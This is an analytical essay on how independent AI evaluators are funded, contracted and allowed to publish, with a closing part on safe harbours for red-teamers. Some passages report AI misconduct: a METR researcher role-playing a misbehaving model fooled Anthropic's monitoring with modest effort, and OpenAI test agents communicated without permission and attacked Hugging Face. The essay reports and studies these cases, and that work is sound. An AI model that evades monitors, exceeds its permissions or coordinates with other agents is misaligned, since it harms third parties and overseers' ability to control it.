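Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, had made a broader argument a few days earlier. He traced connections among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, the AI companies and the charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up self-described independent evaluators, and staff move among all three. The head of Guidelight, for example, had been an adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a university centre with funding from the movement, and a programme director at one of its philanthropies.

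This shows that the people know one another and that much of the money has related origins, but not that any evaluation came out wrong. Bak-Coleman accepts that his argument concerns structure and public trust more than individual intentions, and he asks how readers would feel about an evaluator of oil companies with the same connections to BP and Shell. They would probably be suspicious. But the comparison leaves out that many of the donors fund this work because they think AI is dangerous. That could bias an evaluator towards alarm as easily as towards leniency, and a donor who also owns AI shares has reasons to want both.

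People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by referring him to AEF-1, which led to his second. This answers only part of his objection, because AEF-1 doesn't ask about donors' holdings. AEF-1 was also partly written by the people he is criticising. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) and the standard's list of authors show that staff of METR and Transluce helped to write it, and both organisations now apply it to themselves. New professions normally write their own rules, but outsiders with experience of conflict rules elsewhere would probably have included a question about recent jobs.

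The terms of evaluators' contracts were not public, so Adan and colleagues had to judge the evaluators' independence from visible signs.

### Embedded evaluators

Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. In the United States, however, those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the power company does not choose them, whereas an AI company chooses its embedded evaluators. The evaluators may then spend months among the company's staff and come to see problems as the staff do.

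The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 tries to make up for this with five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, control what they write, and disclose and mitigate conflicts. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
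3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to reach the company's board directly and publish, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect specified interests such as security and privacy.
4. The company should not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue after such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

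The first condition is much stricter than AEF-1. It would ban ownership by any frontier company, including a competitor of the company being evaluated, as well as other significant business that AEF-1 allows. The fourth addresses the fear of losing work after a harsh report, although the letter doesn't specify a funding source. The letter has no look-back period or rule on donors' holdings, but its signatories describe the list as incomplete.

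On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still couldn't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Withholding the architecture goes beyond the exceptions in the Forum's letter, unless Anthropic's own risk assessors can't see it either. Reuters reported that METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio has the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The approval requirement falls well short of the editorial control in the Forum's first condition, though Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage.

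Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Accenture has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help clients adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for businesses, Accenture would have a harder time selling its Claude-related services.

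Faculty's staff may be able to ignore this, and a consulting firm that hid a serious flaw would put its own clients at risk. But the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Forum's ban on other significant business. Anthropic could reply that the letter doesn't apply because Faculty is not an embedded evaluator. AEF-1 would allow the arrangement as long as Anthropic did not control Faculty and Faculty disclosed the relationship. The arrangement invites comparison with accounting, where Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it.

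OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November 2026, including Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, in a $50 million funding round. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of OpenAI's closest competitors owns part of one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

Bak-Coleman's main example of the gap in section 2.2 is Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor. He notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and investors in large funding rounds often have none. If Anthropic has no control, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, while the Forum's letter might not allow the arrangement, depending on whether a minority stake counts as ownership. The most likely bias would be towards finding fault with OpenAI, which is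 less worrying for the public than leniency, and OpenAI accepted that risk when it chose Goodfire. The stake could also give OpenAI a reason to show Goodfire less than it shows the other assessors, which would weaken the assessment.

### METR's disclosures about Anthropic

METR has published a test for its own conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person involved contributed to the work, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is better than asking whether the person feels biased, but METR's staff still have to guess how an outsider would react.

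METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a detailed example for judging independence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

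METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. This left a lot of room for judgement, so an evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could have picked a convenient number from that range without inventing anything.

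It is unclear which number Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have liked to hear that its research had doubled in speed. But its chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down, and a high figure could also have alarmed regulators. The evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic had a reason to please the company, but no clear way to do so through the headline number.

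Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, so readers had to take a good deal on trust. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and accepted that the redactions made its work harder for others to check. Readers who see less evidence have to depend more on the evaluator's independence, so the job talks matter more here than they would in a study with open data.

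METR's record gives some reassurance. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared with the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Despite the harsh review in May, by October Anthropic had given METR the widest access of any outside evaluator it works with.

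This is decent evidence that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a developer. But METR is unusually well known, and Anthropic would have attracted unwelcome attention by dropping it. A small evaluator that published an equally critical review might not be invited back, and outsiders would probably not hear about it.

### What happens when the audited company stops paying

The best causal evidence on who should pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment they ran with the state's environmental regulator. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Each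 plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, and the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system. These plants were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Technicians then remeasured the pollution at some of the plants, and the auditors did not know which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

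Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by a fairly modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

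The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and whether anybody checked the results. A central fund without the random assignment and repeat measurements might have achieved much less.

AI audits differ from those in Gujarat in other ways too. The law required the Gujarat audits, and the regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the limits, so plants had a strong reason to want false readings and couldn't avoid an honest auditor by cancelling the audit. Most frontier developers can cancel an audit. They also face milder consequences from a bad report, which may reduce the temptation to distort it. Pollution is also easier to check, because a technician can measure the same chimney again. Two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because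 they used different prompts or budgets, so a disagreement between them is weaker evidence that somebody cheated.

The finding that carries over to AI audits is that the same auditors behaved differently under different incentives. Changing who hires auditors and checking a sample of their work may therefore be more effective than choosing honest people and asking them to declare their conflicts. For instance, a second team could repeat some of the biology tester's questions on the same version of the model. Such checks would be easier to arrange if each company had several embedded organisations, as the Forum has requested.

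### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie call current funding for independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable" and argue that trusted institutions should exist before the first disaster. One remedy is pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common fund from which an independent body pays the evaluators.

Suppose six developers each pay a different evaluator. A developer that dislikes a report can end the contract, and the evaluator that wrote it loses its whole income. If the developers instead pay equal shares into a fund that supports all six evaluators, a developer that leaves takes away only a sixth of the money, and the evaluators share the loss, so the critical one can survive. But all six then have a mild reason not to offend any contributor, especially if one pays much more than the rest. Developers could reduce this pressure by committing their money several years ahead.

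A funding pool would do little good if each developer still chose its own evaluator, because the developer could shop around for a lenient one, as the banks did with the rating agencies. The body that runs the pool would therefore also need to assign the evaluators, and the contributors could not be allowed to run it. Reuters reported that experts already worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing who reviews them.

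Developers would have some legitimate objections to an assigned evaluator. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to open its systems to a company in which Anthropic owned a large share, and any developer would worry about an evaluator with poor security. The pool could let developers reject a candidate for stated reasons and publish how often each developer did so. Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from, and someone to decide who qualifies. For a subject such as virology, there may be only a handful of qualified evaluators. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and presents its report in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

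Even a well-run pool would address only some of the ties between evaluators and developers. It could buy computing for evaluators so that they no longer needed free tokens, and make them less dependent on donors with shares in AI companies. It would not stop an evaluator from applying for a job at the developer, so the rules would still need a look-back period and a question about job negotiations. Because the pool would be voluntary, a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could also keep paying its share but refuse to provide the model.

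## Rules on reporting and publication

A well-funded evaluator with no ties to the developer may still have no right to publish what it finds. Suppose the biology tester in the earlier example discovers that the new model, with its classifiers off, gives good advice on a laboratory step that amateurs usually fail at. An engineer mentions that the company saw the same result two months ago. The company has a good reason to keep the advice secret, but a much weaker reason to hide how long it has known about the result.

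### The contract and the draft

The contract that both sides sign before there are any findings largely determines what the evaluator can report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such contracts cover access, information handling, independence and legal protection for the evaluator. It also cautions that giving a developer too much control over the evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility.

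A company can narrow an evaluator's report in two ways. A non-disclosure agreement that covers everything the evaluator hears on the premises would keep anything an engineer says there secret, even if the evaluator could still publish the test scores. Or the contract could limit the scope to the model's performance on a fixed set of laboratory tasks, which would exclude what the company already knew. Readers are less likely to notice a narrow scope than a redaction, because it leaves no visible gaps in the report. A code can address this by requiring evaluators to state who set the scope and what they asked to examine but could not.

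The evaluator then writes a draft. Editorial control means that the evaluator decides the report's conclusions, evidence and wording. AEF-1 covers this under analytic autonomy. An evaluator with editorial control can still show the company the draft. SecureBio, for example, shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information.

A company's review of a report before publication can improve it, since the company may notice that the evaluator used the wrong settings or misread a log. The company can also ask for gentler wording, and an evaluator that hopes to work with the company again may agree. A slow review can do as much damage as a hostile one if it delays the report until weeks after the model's release. A code could therefore set a deadline for the company's comments and require the evaluator to describe the changes it made in response.

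### Redaction

SecureBio withholds dangerous biological information and protected intellectual property from its public reports. It decides what is dangerous by using a reference set of requests that models should refuse, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. Developers may not redact results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

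These rules would protect the tester's score in the example. They are less clear about the engineer's remark, which is unfavourable to the company but arguably also confidential business information. SecureBio's published practices don't name anyone to settle such a dispute, so a company could still limit what the report includes by defining confidential information broadly in the contract.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators would also put a time limit on redactions. For instance, a developer could hide a weakness in its classifiers while it fixed them, and the evaluator would restore the paragraph on an agreed date. This works well for security flaws and business plans, which become less sensitive with time, but would be a bad rule for advice on making a virus, which may be just as dangerous in five years. SecureBio's practices set no expiry date for either kind of material,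 so a trade secret could stay out of a report long after it had stopped being valuable.

### Publication and the system card

Many readers will see only the developer's summary of the tester's work in the system card. The developer could accurately write that an outside expert found little danger with all safeguards on and leave out what the expert found with the classifiers off. To keep companies from taking its findings out of context, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where public disclosure is appropriate. It also publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

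An evaluator can publish its own report only if its contract allows it. Even an evaluator with good rules may accept a weaker arrangement to get access, as SecureBio did with Anthropic. A code for developers could help by requiring the system card to link to the evaluator's report or state that the developer did not permit one. METR staff have contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations were rigorous. It currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

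### Audit cards

Even a complete set of results can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the evaluator got them. *Audit Cards* (2025), from April of that year, proposes a standard template for this context. It has six parts:

| Part | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| The evaluators | Their expertise and background |
| What they evaluated | The scope and goal, the type of evaluation, whether testing continues, and when the results become obsolete |
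| How they evaluated it | The set-up, how to interpret the scores, and why the tests are evidence about the stated goal |
| Access and resources | The level of access, and the computing, time and money available |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest, and their pay and incentives |
| Review and communication | Who reviewed the work, how to give feedback, what the key terms mean, who can see the results, and a short summary |

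Throughout the card, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. In the biology example, the tester would have to explain why a model's answers to written questions about viruses are evidence that it could help somebody in a laboratory. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds that readers need to know what kind of use a test represents. A test of ordinary use may reveal little about what a malicious expert could do with the model.

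Audit cards and AEF-1 both cover access and conflicts of interest, but AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, while an audit card mainly helps readers interpret a result. An evaluation could meet every AEF-1 condition and still need a card to explain what its score means. Neither document would help much if a non-disclosure agreement prevented the evaluator from disclosing the relevant information.

### A completed disclosure

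METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 came with a completed AEF-1 checklist. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. According to Meyers, in *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings*, none of the four companies involved had approval rights over the conclusions.

Some of the published findings were unflattering. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. A company with a veto over publication might have preferred to release only this second, more reassuring finding.

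The checklist should show readers the terms behind such findings, but Bak-Coleman found no mention in it of a contributor's recent job at OpenAI.

METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its release. Periodic assessments would also make reporting easier, because the evaluator would not have to finish drafting its report, and the company would not have to finish reviewing it, in the last days before a launch.

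### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR then called for structured investigations of serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers. OpenAI brought in METR, and the two reached an agreement on 29 July.

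METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

The agreement limited METR to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, but the agreement left out three topics from that proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the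 behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. METR could therefore give a good account of what the agents had done without judging whether OpenAI had been careless.

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not query the main model. It asked for data and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI at first supplied about 80 transcripts of the agents' work, and added about 200 when METR asked for more. METR suspected that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then provided a much larger set. METR estimated that the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they had used to communicate.

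There was too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. METR disclosed that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. The drafts went back and forth for more than three weeks:

| Dates in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
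| 29–31 July | METR makes its first visit |
| 1–2 August | METR submits a draft, OpenAI comments, and METR revises it |
| 5–7 August | METR returns to OpenAI and submits an expanded report |
| 12–13 August | OpenAI sends comments and redactions, and METR revises the report |
| 15–19 August | METR examines the larger set of transcripts and expands the report again |
| 20–21 August | OpenAI sends more comments and redactions, and METR revises the report |
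| 24 August | OpenAI sends its last redactions and edits |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |

In its 91-page public report, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI removed some figures, technical details and context about how the main model was trained and used. It also allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

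METR kept one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes a redaction. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important gap, METR could have used this statement to warn readers that something was missing.

OpenAI's comments also led METR to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. This shows that an evaluator can feel pressure to soften a report even when the company cooperates and pays no fee.

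OpenAI used METR's work in its own report, but METR did not see that report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism of the terms is fair, although OpenAI was more generous than the original two-day plan required. It invited METR back twice, and METR's report would have been much poorer otherwise.

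### The dismissals at OpenAI

An investigation like this also depends on employees willing to answer questions. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and declined to give details,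 saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers dispute this. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The researchers' open letter, described in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, says he took care to remove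 sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not shown what the researchers disclosed, and the only accounts of what OpenAI told the researchers come from the researchers themselves. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against a critic.

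The dispute does show how exposed employees are when only company policy governs their contact with evaluators. The company writes the policy, investigates the alleged breach and decides the punishment. In the biology example, the engineer who mentioned the earlier result may have thought that helping the tester was part of the job, and would have little evidence for that if a manager later disagreed. Whistleblower law may protect some disclosures, but an employee can't easily work out which ones in the middle of a conversation.

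The three researchers feared that their dismissal would discourage former colleagues from speaking openly. Nobody has measured whether it did, and an evaluator would find it hard to tell, because cautious employees can answer every question but volunteer less information. OpenAI repeated its commitment to outside assessors in its October statement and signed agreements with four firms in November, so it did not abandon outside assessment altogether.

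A code could reduce the risk of employees being unfairly punished for speaking to an evaluator. It could require companies to state in writing which employees may do so and what they may share. It could also require companies to give written reasons for any punishment over such contact, and to have someone outside the employee's chain of command review it. These rules would also help a company that dismissed someone for a real leak, because it could prove its case to the reviewer without making the leaked information public.

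## Rules for red-teamers who test without a contract

Unlike embedded evaluators and the employees who talk to them, other people who test a public AI model usually have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of service they accepted when they opened an account. Suppose the developer in the virus example has released its model, and a university biologist with an ordinary paid account wants to test its safeguards. The biologist would have to ask for the kind of advice that the company forbids its customers to seek.

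### The position of an uninvited tester

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. The terms were meant to deter criminals, but they also let a company close a well-meaning researcher's account or sue the researcher.

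A ban is the more immediate risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting what the artist called its "visual plagiarism problem". The lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. A ban would also stop the biologist's other research that depends on the model. Researchers can avoid this risk by testing models they can download and run on their own computers, such as Meta's Llama 2.

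The legal risk comes mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against anyone who gets around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are also crimes. Talking a chatbot out of a refusal does not obviously break either law, but a researcher might have to pay a lawyer to argue the point. For example, when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

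*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes all this as an implicit threat that discourages safety research. The evidence for how much it does so is anecdotal. In informal conversations with Longpre and colleagues, researchers described choosing milder subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts. These conversations left out anyone the risk had deterred completely, so they may understate the problem. But Longpre and colleagues also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and nobody has counted the researchers who broke a company's terms without consequences.

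### A disclosure policy, step by step

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a company's published rules for outsiders who look for flaws in its systems. It usually includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who follow the rules in good faith. A bug bounty adds a payment. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws was one of the 2023 White House pledges. Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 is one example, and the company runs its bounty through HackerOne, which hosts such programmes.

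The policy first limits what people may test. Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), harmful content and false answers, which it asks people to report to a separate email address. The biologist's work therefore falls outside the bounty's scope, and the biologist can't count on its safe harbour. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks that work against Claude's protections in general, but only from researchers it has invited.

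Even when a target is permitted, prohibited acts include disrupting the service, breaking into other people's accounts, tricking employees and demanding money for silence. Testers must also label their accounts and traffic, which makes it easier to tell them apart from real attackers. They may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists.

The rules on data are stricter. Testers must avoid opening any messages or files on Anthropic's systems and must report any they open by accident. They may not keep copies. Testers who find a flaw that exposes files should report the flaw without reading the files.

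The tester then sends Anthropic a private report with a working demonstration and enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days. The company may reject unproven reports from automated scanners or AI models.

Next, the company needs time to fix the flaw. In conventional software security, the person who found it usually keeps quiet for 90 days. Anthropic's bounty policy promises prompt action "to the extent feasible" but gives no deadline of its own, although it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Anthropic is much more exact about flaws that its own models find in other people's software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) sets out the limits for those reports:

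| Event | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a serious flaw | After 90 days | After 30 days |
| Anthropic publishes any other flaw | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Anthropic releases full technical details | 45 days after a fix | 30 days after a fix |
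| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic shortened the limits because different AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for three months. It will agree on longer timetables for some software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. The case for shorter limits applies equally to flaws in Anthropic's own products, but Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* does not generally cover reports that outsiders send to the company.

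In principle, researchers publish a flaw only after the company has fixed it. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until it gives written permission. Without a fixed deadline, a slow company could delay publication for a long time. Companies don't always tell the public themselves, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that all three companies paid for reports of flaws in their AI agents but published no advisory. They also didn't enter the flaws in the standard public catalogue, which security software uses to warn people running vulnerable versions.

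Only the first report that Anthropic can reproduce earns the reward. A report that only leads the company to add a warning to its documentation may earn $100. If AI models keep finding the same flaws, more testers will do careful work and receive nothing because someone else's agent reported the flaw first.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

These rules assume that a company can repeat what the tester did and see the same result. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pointed out that AI systems are probabilistic. It is hard to identify exactly what harm they cause and how, so the harm is also harder to fix.

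Suppose the biologist finds a question that gets dangerous advice once in every 50 attempts on average. If each attempt is independent, an engineer who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing no dangerous advice. The engineer would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A useful report would give the number of attempts and failures, as well as the question and the model version. The company would also have to decide how rare the failure must be to count as fixed, since the failure rate may never reach zero.

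It can also be unclear who should get the report. A question that gets past the safeguards of one company's model may work on a competitor's too, and many other businesses build products on the same models. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that he did not know whom to notify when a flaw in a model also affected every business using it. Conventional security has established rules for this, but he described his own procedure for AI flaws as little more than writing a paper and putting it online. Anthropic's policy allows researchers to report similar flaws to other companies but asks them not to share details of the original flaw with third parties. When the two flaws are identical, it is hard to report one without revealing the other.

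Some harms, such as a model discriminating against job applicants, have nothing to do with computer security. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research, warned that legal protections for such research need to cover bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs explicitly. The biologist's test is a borderline case because it tries to defeat a safeguard, as a security test does, but the danger is to the public rather than to the company's computers.

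Some of the workshop's speakers thought people exaggerate these differences. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, thought finding AI flaws was very similar to finding software flaws. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that ordinary secure programming would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Existing disclosure policies probably work well enough for that half, but they work much less well for a model that sometimes produces dangerous output.

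To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, common rules of conduct for researchers, and disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include a safe harbour. It also calls for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it might affect. The biologist could then file one report, and a coordinator would work out which companies needed it.

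### The two safe harbours

In 2024, several companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as access to other people's accounts. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two broader promises to anyone who researches any kind of flaw in good faith and follows a disclosure policy.

The legal safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If somebody else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith.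 Anthropic and Meta both had that discretion at the time.

A researcher with this protection could still lose an account, so the proposal adds a technical safe harbour. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would also offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

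For the legal promise, Longpre and colleagues have a good answer to the worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. The protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, so it wouldn't cover someone who sold the dangerous advice or ignored the disclosure rules.

This answer is less convincing for the technical promise, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the questions are still coming in. If it lets a would-be bioterrorist continue, a later investigation won't help much. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. Companies unwilling to share that decision could block suspicious accounts as usual but let an independent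 reviewer hear appeals. Advance approval seems better for virology, but appeals would probably be enough for research on plagiarism or political bias, where a few extra answers do little damage.

### Protections on offer in 2026

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the exact limits remained unclear. OpenAI still invites good-faith hackers to report flaws and runs a bug bounty.

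On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that other companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. According to HackerOne, the text covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and research on unintended outputs, so it could protect the biologist.

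That protection depends on two decisions by the company. It has to choose the AI safe harbor, because HackerOne only turns on the older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers conventional security research, by default in new programmes. It also has to include its model in the programme, because adopting the AI version doesn't change the list of things that people may test. The text comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but HackerOne's announcement does not mention the appeals that were central to the technical half.

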